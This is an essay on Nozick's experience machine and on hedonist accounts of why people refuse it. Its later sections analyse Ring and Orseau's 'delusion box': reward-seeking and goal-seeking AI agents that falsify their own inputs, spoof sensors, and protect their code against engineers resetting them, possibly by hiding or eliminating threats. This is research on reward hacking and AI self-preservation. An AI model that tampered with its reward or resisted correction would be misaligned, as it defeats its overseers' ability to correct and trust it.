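Even on the most favourable interpretation, comparing two lives that feel the same cannot show how much reality matters. Lin's argument does not depend on this, because hedonism implies that reality has no value in itself, so any positive value would refute it. But a very small value would hardly matter in practice. One reader who commented on Crisp's essay could not think of any piece of knowledge good enough to outweigh a severe migraine. If contact with reality had similarly little value, hedonism would be false but would still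 give nearly the right advice.

Weijers and Nicholls propose returning to a comparison in which the real life is less pleasant than the simulated one. One person spends his whole life on a perfect machine without ever knowing it, and his experiences are very positive overall. Another spends her whole life in reality, and her experiences are only slightly positive. Both lives are very different from the reader's own, which should reduce status-quo bias. Readers rate each life from 1 to 10 on how good it was for the person who lived it. They can give both lives the same score, and they don't have to choose one.

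Weijers and Nicholls say it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false unless the vast majority of acceptable responses favour the life on the machine. The small majority who chose the machine for Boris in Weijers's own survey falls far short of this demanding standard. But his students were making a choice, not rating two completed lives, so the new test might give a different result.

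## How hedonists explain the refusal

Nearly half of Weijers's students thought that reality would be better for Boris. A prudential hedonist can accept that these students were sincere, and that many people want contact with reality for its own sake. She then has to explain why people came to value something that, on her view, isn't good for them in itself. A psychological hedonist has a harder job. She can't accept that anyone wants reality for its own sake, so she has to explain what pleasure people are pursuing when they turn down a lifetime of pleasure.

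### How happiness could create a desire for reality

Silverstein gives a detailed hedonist explanation in *In Defense of Happiness*. He thinks most people would refuse even a machine they trusted, so he does not attribute the refusal to fear of breakdowns. He grants that they want to "track reality" and asks how they acquired this desire.

His answer combines two ideas. The first, held by the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, is that happiness strengthens the desires that led to it and unhappiness weakens them. Someone may take up philosophy because she enjoys it, and after years of enjoyment want to do it for its own sake. She would then carry on for a while even if the enjoyment stopped, though enough bad experiences would eventually end the desire. The second is the paradox of hedonism, which the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick described in the nineteenth century. People who aim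 only at their own happiness tend to miss it, as an artist would lose much of the pleasure of painting if she kept checking whether she was having any. In ordinary life, caring about friends, work and knowledge therefore makes people happier, which strengthens these desires until people care about such things more than about happiness.

On Silverstein's account, people develop a desire for reality because they usually suffer when they trust a liar or ignore a symptom. The desire persists when Nozick offers them a machine on which deception would never hurt them. Silverstein concludes that their refusal does not count against hedonism, because they want reality only as a result of its usual connection with happiness.

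This defence is quite strong. If the psychology is right, people would refuse the machine whether or not reality was good for them, so their refusal is little evidence either way. Silverstein says it is enough if happiness is a large part of the explanation for our desires, even if it is not their only source.

But he also makes the bolder claim that all our desires point towards happiness, and that this would be a mysterious coincidence unless happiness were the only thing good for us in itself. This claim does require happiness to fully explain our desires. There is also no coincidence to explain, because if happiness strengthens desires, the ones that survive will be those that have been linked with happiness, whatever is good for people. A teacher's praise may explain why a child believes that seven eights are fifty-six, but it doesn't follow that arithmetic is about praise.

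Silverstein tells readers to distrust their intuitions about cases far removed from ordinary life, yet he relies on such a case himself. To show that desires are a poor guide to well-being, he imagines a world in which tobacco companies have made cigarettes so addictive that nearly everyone wants to smoke for its own sake. The smokers don't enjoy it, and they refuse a cure. He expects readers to doubt that smoking does these people any good, and most surely will. But this world is about as strange as Nozick's experience machine, so he needs a reason to trust readers' reactions to one and not the other.

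Bramble asks how a desire for contact with reality would produce the judgment that such contact is good for people in general. This is a serious gap in the explanation, because a man can want to climb mountains without thinking that his neighbour would be better off climbing them. Bramble adds that he finds it obvious that plugging in would not be best, although he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake. This is weaker evidence against the explanation, since he could have picked up the judgment from people who do have the desire.

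Silverstein also suggests an explanation that does not depend on where desires come from. Readers may find life on the machine ugly, or unworthy of a human being, and mistake this reaction for a judgment about well-being. Nozick's condition that everyone else may plug in does not rule this out, because floating in a tank is no more admirable when everyone does it. The philosopher James Griffin insisted that he preferred reality because it would make "a better life for me to live". Silverstein doubts that Griffin could know which standard he was applying, but the same doubt applies to a hedonist who says that life on the machine is ugly and still good for the person living it.

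### Useful attitudes and inherited ones

Hewitt, who also publishes as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, argues that hedonism may justify the attitudes that seem to count against it. In the actual world, people may get the most pleasure by treating some things other than pleasure as ends in themselves. A father who judged every evening with his daughter by how much he was enjoying it would probably enjoy those evenings less, and so would she. A hedonist who wanted him to have a pleasant life should hope that he values her company for its own sake. If he then refuses the machine because of her, he is acting on an attitude that a hedonist had good reason to encourage.

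If hedonism is true, the father benefits from falsely believing that real time with his daughter is good for him in itself. The hedonist must accept that many people are better off not believing her theory. This is consistent with the theory but makes it harder to test, because she can dismiss any intuition against it as a useful mistake. Hewitt concludes only that anti-hedonist intuitions are far from straightforward evidence that hedonism is false, which leaves open whether it is true.

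In *Reasons and the Good* (2006), Crisp explains the refusal in terms of survival and reproduction rather than pleasure. Fletcher quotes the main steps in *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution* (2007). Hunter-gatherers who brought back more food received a larger share of it, along with esteem and status, so caring about accomplishment was advantageous. Valuing honesty and genuineness was also advantageous, because people who did so were harder to deceive and understood the world better. Crisp asks whether the value we place on accomplishment might be "a kind of collective bad faith" that began with the unreflective practices of our ancestors.

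Crisp concedes that this story does not by itself debunk the value of accomplishment. He is right, because the origin of a belief discredits it only if people would have held it whether or not it was true. Evolution presumably helps to explain why people can count, but nobody therefore doubts that two and two make four. Fletcher complains that Crisp raises the problem of mathematics himself but gives too little guidance on which beliefs an evolutionary story undermines.

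### Whether the value of pleasure survives

The more damaging objection is that the same kind of evolutionary explanation applies to pleasure. Fletcher points out that early humans who enjoyed eating and sex, and who suffered when injured, would have been more likely to survive and have children. Those who enjoyed finding things out would have understood their surroundings better. Evolution would also have favoured individuals and societies that valued pleasure. If an evolutionary origin casts doubt on the value of accomplishment, it seems to cast the same doubt on the value of pleasure, which would leave the hedonist with nothing that is good for anyone.

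To escape this, the hedonist needs to find a difference between the two beliefs. One possible difference is that people know their own pleasures and pains directly. The essay *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* starts from the claim that introspection, looking inward to see what an experience is like, reliably produces true beliefs about experience. A woman with toothache seems to find the badness in the pain itself, and does not infer it from the fact that other people avoid toothache. She has no comparable access to the badness of a deception she never discovers. Evolution may explain why toothache hurts, but she is still right that it does.

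This is probably the hedonist's best reply. A sceptic can accept that the woman knows by introspection that her tooth hurts and that she badly wants the pain to stop, and still deny that she knows this way that the pain is bad for her. Katz (2008) thinks scientific discoveries could bear on the question. Our judgments about pleasure might turn out to be a shared confabulation that evolved recently because it helps people cooperate, or to respond to something deep in the biology of feeling.

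Even if introspection shows that pleasure is good, it cannot show that only pleasure is. For example, a husband cannot tell by introspection whether his wife's fidelity is good for him. To establish hedonism, the hedonist must also discredit every other source of beliefs about value. Evolutionary explanations of those beliefs are so far not nearly specific enough to do this, since a philosopher can invent one for almost any belief.

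### Truth-adjusted hedonism

Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism starts from an unusual account of pleasure. According to a review of his *Pleasure and the Good Life*, he treats pleasure as an attitude a person takes towards some fact or apparent fact, as when she is pleased that her sister has recovered. A sensation, such as the warmth of a bath, is a pleasure only because the person is pleased to be having it. The intensity of the attitude is what matters for her good. Since this kind of pleasure is always pleasure in something, Feldman can count it for more when what she is pleased about is true.

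Suppose a pleasure of size *p* adds *p* to a person's well-being when she takes it in something true, but only *qp* when she takes it in something false, where *q* is at least 0 and less than 1. For example, if a real life contains 60 units of pleasure, all taken in true things, and a machine life contains 100 units, all taken in false things, the real life is better when *q* is below 0.6. If the machine supplies 1,000 units, the real life is better only when *q* is below 0.06. If there is no limit to how much pleasure a life can hold, then for any *q* above zero, some machine life is better than the real one. But if *q* is zero, the deceived businessman's delight in his family's love did him no good at all, which seems too harsh.

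The theory also gives full value to the pleasure of someone who enjoys a warm sensation in the tank, because he is pleased to be having the sensation and really is having it. The same applies to Smart's electrode operator. A machine that produced only pleasant sensations could therefore be better for its user than one that gave him the same amount of pleasure from imaginary friends. Feldman's adjustment addresses deception, which is not what people object to when they reject the electrode operator's life.

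Whether truth-adjusted hedonism is still hedonism depends on what hedonists have to believe. According to Crisp, they hold that only pleasure is good for anyone, and that a pleasure is good only because it is pleasant. Feldman can keep the first claim, because on this theory truth without pleasure adds nothing. He has to give up the second, because two equally intense pleasures can differ in value when only one is pleasure in something true.

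Berkovski, in *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, argues that Feldman's change makes hedonism indistinguishable from anti-hedonism. But on Feldman's theory, someone who learns an important truth and takes no pleasure in it gains nothing, whereas many objective-list theorists would say that the knowledge benefits her anyway. Still, an anti-hedonist could also hold that what is good for people is enjoying real things, and it is hard to see what she and Feldman would then disagree about except the name.

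Mason (2007), in *The Nature of Pleasure*, finds it implausible that a pleasure need not have any feel, which is Feldman's starting point. Crisp (2006), in *Hedonism reconsidered*, defends the older view that enjoyment has a special feeling tone. On that view, truth makes no difference to how good a pleasure is, so Crisp, unlike Feldman, needs his evolutionary explanation of the refusal.

Wendy Donner, whom Silverstein discusses, tries to avoid this choice by treating the cause of an experience as part of the experience. The joy of being loved and its machine-made copy would then be different experiences, even though the person having them could not tell them apart. Silverstein replies that this blurs the distinction hedonism depends on, between experience and the outside world. He is right that it restates the disagreement without settling it, since Nozick could describe the missing contact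 with reality as a missing kind of experience.

### Two hedonist accounts of the choice

None of these defences helps a psychological hedonist. Her claim covers all human motivation, so one clear exception refutes it. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued in *Unto Others* (1998) that refusing the machine is not a clear exception, though they reject psychological hedonism on evolutionary grounds.

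The teaching handout *Altruism and hedonism* (2021) sets out the hedonist replies that Sober and Wilson considered. A hedonist might say that people refuse because of the misery they would feel between deciding to plug in and no longer being aware of that decision. Sober and Wilson reject this for Nozick's reason, that the misery would be brief. They think a similar reply may work if it appeals to the time before the decision. On that reply, a person who is still deliberating finds the idea of an unreal life much more painful than the idea of carrying on as she is.

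This reply changes the theory. Hedonists usually hold that a person chooses whatever she expects to bring her the most pleasure overall, a view we can call expected-pleasure hedonism. Sober and Wilson need present-pleasure hedonism, which holds that she chooses whatever is most pleasant to think of now.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ruth expects to live another forty years, with 50 units of pleasure a year if she stays in reality and 90 a year if she connects to the machine. Connecting would first cause her 10 units of distress while she waits for the electrodes. She feels terrible when she pictures a program imitating her sister, but rather cheerful when she pictures breakfast with her real sister tomorrow.

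| Ruth's option | Pleasure she expects over forty years | How it feels to picture it now |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in reality | 2,000 | +3 |
| Plug in | 3,590 | −8 |

If Ruth is an expected-pleasure hedonist, she should plug in. To change that, the wait would have to reduce her pleasure by more than 1,600 units, as much as she gets in 32 ordinary years. So if she understands and believes the offer but refuses it, expected-pleasure hedonism is false of her. If she is a present-pleasure hedonist, she should refuse, even if she admits that she would be happier on the machine.

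A defender of expected-pleasure hedonism can still question whether Ruth believes the offer. *Altruism and hedonism* compares drugs and cakes, whose pleasures soon wear off, to experience machines that fail. If past disappointments have taught Ruth to expect the same of Nozick's machine, she is not knowingly giving up any pleasure by refusing. Researchers could test this reasonable suggestion by asking people how happy they expect to be on the machine. The forum post *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* describes a variant in which scientists launch the user and the pleasure machine into deep space, where nobody can ever interfere. Most people reportedly still refuse, although being safe from interference does not quite guarantee that the pleasure will last.

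Present-pleasure hedonism has trouble with more ordinary choices. Suppose Ruth needs a painful injection to avoid a serious illness. Picturing the needle is unpleasant, unlike picturing an afternoon at home, but she still goes to the clinic. *Altruism and hedonism* objects that people often put up with unpleasant things for later pleasure, whereas Sober and Wilson's reply seems to imply that people cannot resist immediate gratification.

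The hedonist can answer that Ruth also pictures the illness, which is more unpleasant than picturing the needle. But if thoughts about distant consequences count, so does the thought of forty blissful years in the machine, and the hedonist has to explain why Ruth finds that thought less attractive than the thought of breakfast. Perhaps she pictures the tank more vividly than the bliss. That may well be true of some people, but without independent evidence, the hedonist is only assuming it to make the theory fit.

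It also matters why the thought of the imitation sister upsets Ruth. Silverstein observes that people about to plug in would be distressed because they want more than artificial experiences. If Ruth is upset because she wants her real sister, her distress depends on a desire for something other than pleasure. A hedonist can reply that some thoughts are unpleasant without any such desire, as when people dislike the thought of a harmless spider. This reply is plausible for distress about the wires and the tank, but much less so for distress about the sister.

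### Testing present-pleasure hedonism

If the only evidence that a person found the thought of an option more pleasant is that they chose it, no choice could count against present-pleasure hedonism. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure the feelings separately. They could ask people to picture each option, including its consequences, and rate how they feel before choosing. Such self-reports are crude, but they would make the theory testable. If it is true, people should choose the option they rated higher, whether they are deciding about an experience machine, an injection or a tax return. If people regularly chose the option they felt worse about, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

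Even a positive result would not establish psychological hedonism. Ruth's unpleasant feeling might cause her to refuse even if she isn't trying to relieve it. Bad news about a friend can make someone feel sick and send her to the hospital, but she goes to see the friend, not to feel less sick. Only a person who refuses *in order to* feel better is acting as psychological hedonists say everyone does.

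We can try to separate the aim from the cause with a case adapted from *Altruism and hedonism*. A man's only son has moved to Australia, and they will never meet again. The son will either live and send postcards, or die while someone arranges for postcards to keep arriving, so the father's experience will be the same. The father can save his son by giving up most of his savings. Whichever he chooses, he can take a free drug tonight that will make him forget the whole matter. If he wants only to stop feeling awful, he can keep his money and take the drug, but most fathers would surely pay to save their son.

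A present-pleasure hedonist can say that the father cannot bear the thought of letting his son die, even for the few seconds it takes to choose. Nothing in the case rules this out. But he cannot bear it because of what would happen to his son, so it is unclear what we add by saying that his real aim is a few seconds' relief. Sober and Wilson conclude that the experience machine does not refute psychological hedonism. *Altruism and hedonism* agrees that this is technically right, but only "at a very high cost", which seems fair. Sincere refusals are strong evidence against expected-pleasure hedonism, the view most people have found tempting.

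### Sober and Wilson's evolutionary argument

*Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (Garson 2016) reconstructs Sober and Wilson's own argument against psychological hedonism, which concerns parental care. Natural selection could have made parents care for their children by giving them an ultimate desire for their children's welfare, or by giving them an ultimate desire only for pleasure and making them enjoy childcare. Both arrangements use the same system of beliefs and desires, so neither was obviously less available to our ancestors or obviously required more energy. But a hedonistic parent must also keep believing that childcare will be pleasant. This gives the hedonistic arrangement one more way to fail, so selection is more likely to have produced parents who care about their children directly.

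The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that the belief might be so deeply entrenched that no evidence could dislodge it, which would make the hedonistic parent just as reliable. Garson answers that the belief could still fail to develop, and that even small differences in reliability can matter over evolutionary time. But evolution often produces arrangements that are not the best possible, so the argument shows at most that hedonistic parents are less likely. It also fits awkwardly with Sober and Wilson's treatment of the machine, because the more easily a hedonist can match everything an altruist would do, the less difference there is for natural selection to act on.

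Lemos (2004), in *Psychological hedonism, evolutionary biology, and the experience machine*, takes the opposite side on both questions, arguing that the evolutionary argument is too weak as it stands and that Nozick's case is still a good argument against psychological hedonism. His argument about the machine is more persuasive if his target is expected-pleasure hedonism.

### Pleasure as the cause of a desire

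A weaker claim about pleasure is consistent with the refusal even without these explanations. Garson distinguishes what a desire is for from what keeps it going. On the traditional view, inferential hedonism, people want things other than pleasure only because they believe those things will bring pleasure. Under reinforcement hedonism, people can ultimately want anything, but a desire lasts only if it is associated with pleasure. That pleasure may come from imagination, so a monk who never has sex can want it all his life because he enjoys thinking about it.

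Under reinforcement hedonism, Ruth can want her real sister for the sister's own sake, and a soldier can die for his comrades. Silverstein's account of how people come to want reality is similar. Garson still calls reinforcement hedonism a form of hedonism, because a desire that lost its connection with pleasure would disappear. But people usually reject psychological hedonism because they think someone can ultimately want another person's good, which reinforcement hedonism allows. Similarly, a reward can shape an artificial agent's goal without being the goal.

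Garson finds support for reinforcement hedonism in experiments by the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson. In one, Dickinson let a rat drink sugar water and made it sick a few hours later. The rat kept seeking sugar water until it tasted the water again and immediately felt ill, after which it quickly lost interest. The rat's goal did not change until it had a new experience of the thing it was pursuing.

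If the human desire for reality works in the same way, describing the machine's pleasures should weaken it only a little, while repeated happy visits should weaken it considerably. Nobody can run that experiment with Nozick's machine, and his critics and defenders have so far relied almost entirely on people who have only read about it. Reinforcement hedonism could also be false. Some researchers think that the brain's dopamine signals both cause pleasure and strengthen desires, but that the pleasure itself does not strengthen them. Garson considers the evidence on this inconclusive.

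Research on Parkinson's disease also bears on inferential hedonism. Some patients compulsively want more of the drug L-DOPA, although they do not greatly enjoy it and may realize this. Garson thinks a decisive refutation would need a well-documented case of someone who strongly wants something but expects no pleasure from it at all, and he notes that there seems to be none. But a critic does not need such a case. Ruth expects plenty of pleasure from her real life. Even so, if she knowingly gives up a greater pleasure to keep her sister, and not just to escape an unpleasant thought, then pleasure is not all she wants.

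## The delusion box: agents that falsify their own inputs

Expected-pleasure hedonism is probably false of most people, but a programmer can write an agent that it closely describes. The agent predicts how much reward each course of action would bring and takes the one that would bring the most. We can calculate whether it would plug in instead of running a survey. Ring and Orseau did this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) for this agent and three others that pursue different things.

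### The model

All four agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. No computer could run AIXI exactly. Ring and Orseau use uncomputable agents because only they are certain to find the best strategy, so if one of them falsifies its own inputs, poor reasoning can't be the cause.

At each step, the agent sends an action to its environment and receives an observation. Because it does not know what environment it is in, it starts by giving some probability to every computer program that could be producing its observations, and drops a program when an observation contradicts it. A utility function scores each possible history of actions and observations, and another rule determines how much the agent weights the future. The agent takes the action with the highest expected total of these weighted scores.

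Ring and Orseau then split the environment into an inner environment, which is the world proper, and a delusion box, which stands between that world and the agent's senses. If the inner environment sends out the observation *e*, the agent receives *d*(*e*), where *d* is the program the box is running. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action such as turning a wheel and a program it writes for the box to run. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The inner environment has no access to the program, so nothing in the world reacts to what the agent does with the box.

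The box stands for any way an agent can control its own inputs, such as taping a picture over a lens or reprogramming the hardware that gives out reward. It does not cover every kind of reward hacking. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that earns reward for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and soon learns to drive in circles. Its designers wanted it to explore, but it really is moving forward and its reward is accurate.

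The four agents differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

| Agent | What gives it utility | How it weights the future |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its latest observation, from 0 to 1 | Equally, up to a fixed number of steps ahead |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet its goal, which it can reach only once | Half as much with each further step |
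| Prediction-seeking | Each observation that it predicts correctly | Equally, up to a fixed number of steps ahead |
| Knowledge-seeking | A history that it would have thought improbable at the start | Only one moment counts, a fixed number of steps ahead |

Ring and Orseau call their first agent the reinforcement-learning agent. "Reward-seeking agent" is more exact, because reinforcement learning may or may not produce agents that pursue reward.

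### More reward than honest work can bring

The reward is a number in the agent's observation, so the agent can have the box replace that number with 1, the maximum, and leave the rest of the observation unchanged. The only complication is that the agent may not be sure the box exists.

Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and *r* the average reward per step that it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *P* × 1 per step, even if we count nothing for the case where there is no box. Not using it is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*) × 1, which generously assumes that an agent in a world without a box would get full reward. So the agent will certainly use the box once

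*P* > *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), which rearranges to *P* > 1 / (2 − *r*).

If honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. If it brings 0.9, the threshold is 1 / 1.1, or about 0.91. A better-rewarded agent has to be more confident before it gives up its work, but the threshold reaches 1 only when *r* does, so raising the reward to anything less than 1 only delays the switch.

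These thresholds are upper limits. Ring and Orseau say the agent uses the box "no later than" this point because both assumptions are biased against the box. Suppose instead that the agent expects *r* from honest work whether or not the box exists, and nothing from trying to use a box that doesn't exist. Then it should switch as soon as *P* exceeds *r*, which is 0.5 in the first example and 0.9 in the second. If a failed attempt would lose it no reward, any chance that the box exists is enough.

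Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems with full proofs. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, agrees that the arguments are incomplete, but he accepts their conclusion and notes that the arguments don't depend on the particular way AIXI assigns probabilities. The main gap is that Ring and Orseau assume the agent has already explored enough to be confident that the box exists.

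An agent might never discover a delusion box if its initial beliefs discourage it from exploring. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, simulated an agent on a grid. The agent started out believing that the squares next to it were very probably traps. It lost 1 point per step by waiting in its corner but would have lost 5 points per step forever in a trap, so it stayed in the corner for the whole run and never found out that there were no traps.

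A more recent argument, in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025), closes this gap by assuming that an agent can manipulate its reward in every situation, that doing so always brings the maximum of 1, and that honest work brings at most *r* on average, where *r* is less than 1. An agent that works honestly for one step loses at least 1 − *r* on average and gains nothing later, because it could have manipulated the reward on the next step anyway. This holds however heavily the agent discounts the future. The proof is complete and takes only a few lines, but its assumptions leave out most of what might stop a real system. For example, engineers who noticed the manipulation might remove the opportunity.

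Aslanides also built a small demonstration in which an agent searches a grid for a dispenser that pays 100 points. The grid also contains a tile that rewrites the agent's sensors so that every observation carries a reward of about 10<sup>16</sup>. The agent can plan six moves ahead. It searched for the dispenser normally while the tile was too far away to enter its plans, but headed straight for the tile once it was within six moves. After the agent reached the tile, every action was equally rewarding and it did nothing useful.

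### A faster way to the goal

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination without going there, so it stops driving. This example can also illustrate Ring and Orseau's argument about the goal-seeking agent.

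Suppose that three false readings in a row would satisfy the car's goal, and that the real journey takes ten steps. The goal-seeking agent values success half as much for each step it has to wait. The real journey is therefore worth 2<sup>−10</sup>, or about 0.001, and the false readings are worth 2<sup>−3</sup>, or 0.125, if the box exists. The car uses the box when

*P* × 2<sup>−3</sup> > 2<sup>−10</sup>, or *P* > 2<sup>−7</sup>.

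That is one chance in 128, or about 0.8%. Each extra step in the real journey halves the threshold again. If the real journey were as short as the false one, the threshold would be 1 and the argument would give the car no reason to use the box.

The car's utility function is defined over its observations. It returns 1 if a series of readings shows an arrival, regardless of the car's actual position. By this standard, the only one the car has, it has reached its goal seven steps early, though its designers would say that it has failed and fooled itself. The result would be different if they had defined the goal over the car's position in the world, as the car models it.

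The low threshold also depends on the agent's impatience. If the car did not discount the future and was certain to complete the real journey, the journey would be worth 1 and the box only *P*, so the car would drive. If it instead had a 60% chance of completing the journey, it would use the box once *P* exceeded 0.6. The reward-seeking agent uses the box because it can't get a constant reward of 1 without it, whereas a goal-seeking agent can get full utility without the box and uses it only because it is quicker or more certain.

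### Predictable inputs and surprising ones

The prediction-seeking agent gets utility from correct predictions, and the easiest sequence to predict is one it wrote itself. If it programs the box to show it only zeros, it will predict every later input correctly.

Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will realize this before it understands the rest of its world. Each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities, so an agent that first gave its true environment a probability of one in a million will make about 20 mistakes before it learns exactly which environment it is in. But it only needs to learn that there is a delusion box of some kind. If it first gave that a probability of one in a thousand, about ten mistakes are enough to convince it. It then blocks out the world, because further observations could only lead to more mistakes.

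The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, has a reason to leave the delusion box alone. Its utility is the negative of the probability it first gave to the history it ends up with, so it does best when its observations rule out as many environments as possible. Suppose it starts with eight equally likely environments, all containing a box, and three yes-or-no observations would tell it which one it is in. If it makes those observations, it ends up with a history to which it gave a probability of 1/8, so its utility is −1/8. If it instead uses the box to fill its senses with zeros, all eight environments remain possible. It was certain to see zeros if it asked for them, so its utility is −1.

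Ring and Orseau claim only that this agent will not use the box *consistently*. They argue this for an agent that plans with full knowledge of its environment, and expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, since it is the only one of the four that behaves as its designers intended.

This recommendation is too optimistic. The agent seeks improbable observations, and in Ring and Orseau's model it learns from them because every environment is a deterministic program and each surprise rules some programs out. But a noisy world can surprise an agent without teaching it anything. Aslanides put a source of random noise next to the starting position of two agents that seek improbable observations, and both agents stopped exploring and watched the noise. A third agent, which valued changes in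 its beliefs, ignored the noise and explored normally. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argues that the agent has a reason to prefer the world to the box only if its programs cannot generate true randomness, because otherwise it could surprise itself forever.

Hibbard also objects that hardly anyone wants an agent only for what it finds out. A knowledge-seeking car would not use the delusion box, but it would take its passengers home only if it could learn something from the route. It might also gather resources or run experiments that its designers would hate.

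Still, the knowledge-seeking agent shows that an agent can have an input-based goal and keep observing the world, provided that it can't fabricate the inputs it needs. Its utility function takes only its own history as input, as do those of the other three agents, which Ring and Orseau describe as interested only in "some inner value" and not in the environment.

### When the agent can lose its code

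So far the agents risk nothing by using the box, because nothing in the environment can harm them. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's code inside the inner environment, where other things can read and rewrite it. They compare the agents with a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever its code is the same as at the start, and 0 otherwise.

They work out the reward-seeking agent's behaviour for a special case in which the environment can change the agent's code in only one way, by replacing it with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero. The original agent sets its reward to 1, so it gets a reward of 1 exactly when its code is intact. Its utility function therefore gives the same result as the survival agent's at every step. Since the two agents also weight the future in the same way, they have the same best strategy.

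An agent that has given itself full reward can still be dangerous, because it has to prevent anyone from taking the reward away. In the special case where it has falsified only the reward number, it still receives all its other information and can see threats coming. A cleaning robot in this position would no longer need to clean to get its reward, but it would have a strong reason to watch an engineer coming to reset it.

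Ring and Orseau think that real reward-seeking agents could behave just like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". This depends on what would happen to the agent's reward if someone changed its code. In the special case, the only possible change reduces the reward to zero. If the engineers were going to install a new version that also set its reward to 1, the old version would lose no reward and would have no reason to resist. The agent protects its code only as a means of protecting its stream of reward.

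Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied how AIXI would treat its own death, and found that rescaling the rewards can turn a suicidal agent into a self-preserving one. If death counts as a reward of zero, it is the lowest possible reward for an agent whose rewards run from 0 to 1, but the highest for one whose rewards run from −1 to 0. With a delusion box, the second agent could give itself a constant reward of 0 and would then have no preference between living and dying.

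Survival is harder for the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents because they have to replace their observations to get what they want from the box, and an agent that sees only zeros can't see a threat. The goal-seeking agent may look for a safe place before it uses the box. Ring and Orseau suggest it could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. It may instead pursue its goal in the world if that is not too dangerous. The prediction-seeking agent faces what they call a "cruel dilemma", because the information that would keep it alive also leads it to make mistakes.

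The knowledge-seeking agent also needs to survive, since a simpleton learns nothing, but it gets no utility from surviving in a world that no longer surprises it. The pure survival agent, by contrast, may never retry an action that once made it lose its code for a step, and so may never discover that the action has become safe.

### How the box differs from Nozick's machine

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, connects the delusion box with the experience machine. She argues that a reward-maximizing agent reasons like a hedonistic utilitarian, so its self-delusion should not be surprising. The two are similar, but a utilitarian counts everyone's pleasure and might stay off the machine to help other people, while Ring and Orseau's agent counts only its own reward. The agent is closer to the person described by expected-pleasure hedonism, who would plug in as soon as she understood and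 believed the offer.

Roff suggests that designers might set a point at which an agent has had enough reward. The agent still has an incentive to use manipulation if that is the easiest way to reach that point, as happened with the trained agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026).

The two devices differ most in what they do to the user's beliefs. Nozick's user is wrong about nearly everything, while the reward-seeking agent changes only one number, its reward. It can still observe the world accurately, reason about it and act in it, and it can choose at every step what the box will do. Ring and Orseau similarly contrast the agent with people who take drugs, who often lose some of their ability to think or to notice their surroundings.

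The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are more like Nozick's user, since they blind themselves. Unlike the user, though, they can do this without coming to believe anything false, because the history they reason from includes their own actions, and therefore the programs they sent to the box. The car that reads "arrived" on its receiver can work out that it is still in the garage. "Delusion" is therefore a misleading name for the way these agents falsify their inputs.

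How much an agent can still see depends on which inputs it has to falsify. In Ring and Orseau's model, the reward arrives as a separate number that the agent can overwrite. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses a similar arrangement, in which the agent can reach a state where its sensor reports a reward of 1 whatever the true reward is. In the later model by Everitt and colleagues, a separate program computes the reward from observations, so the agent has to feed it false observations.

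One example is an agent on a grid that earns reward for each diamond it appears to have brought to a goal area. It sees only four squares at a time, and it can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to parts of a camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four squares with fakes and then going to the goal area, but once they are covered it can't see where anything is. If the agent and the reward program share a camera, the incentive to tamper is weaker because the agent loses information it may need. The incentive is stronger if they have separate cameras, since the agent can cover one and keep watching through the other. A cleaning robot that tapes a picture over its only lens sees nearly as little of the real world as the person in the tank, but unlike that person, it knows its view is fake.

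Everitt and colleagues list virtual reality as a real human example, since people use headsets partly to "fool" their own sense of being somewhere interesting. Someone wearing a headset knows it, so in this respect she is closer to Ring and Orseau's agents than to Nozick's user. But knowing probably makes her enjoy the view less, whereas an agent values a reward of 1 just as much when it knows where the reward came from.

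The user also doesn't have to look after the experience machine, since Nozick told readers to ignore who would service the machines. In Ring and Orseau's second model, nobody looks after the agent, and once it has set its reward to 1, it only has to protect that arrangement.

The experience machine and the delusion box support inferences in opposite directions. Nozick started with a choice and tried to infer what people value, which is difficult because people might also refuse the machine out of fear of the tank, duty to family or attachment to their present lives. Ring and Orseau wrote their agents' utility functions, so they start with what an agent values and infer its choice, without those other motives interfering. When the reward-seeking agent uses the box, we learn nothing about whether contact with reality is valuable, for it or for anyone else, because its designers never made such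 contact count in its decision.

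## Agents whose goals are about the world

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking, goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents use the delusion box because each scores its own inputs. We can call such goals input-based. An agent could instead have a world-based goal, scoring its best estimate of the state of the world. A cleaning robot has an input-based goal if it ranks outcomes by what its camera will show, and a world-based goal if it ranks them by how clean it expects the floor to be. Both robots need the camera, but the second uses the image only as evidence about the floor, and a picture it had taped over the lens would not be evidence of how clean the floor is.

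### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard proposed this kind of agent as an answer to the delusion box. The agent infers the most probable model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, then computes utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this with how he cares about his dogs. He can't see them, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and he believes they are resting because he can't hear them. He judges how happy they are from this mental model, and he would avoid a delusion that stopped him from keeping it accurate. If he watches a film, he will see and hear things that are not happening, but he will not update his beliefs about the dogs.

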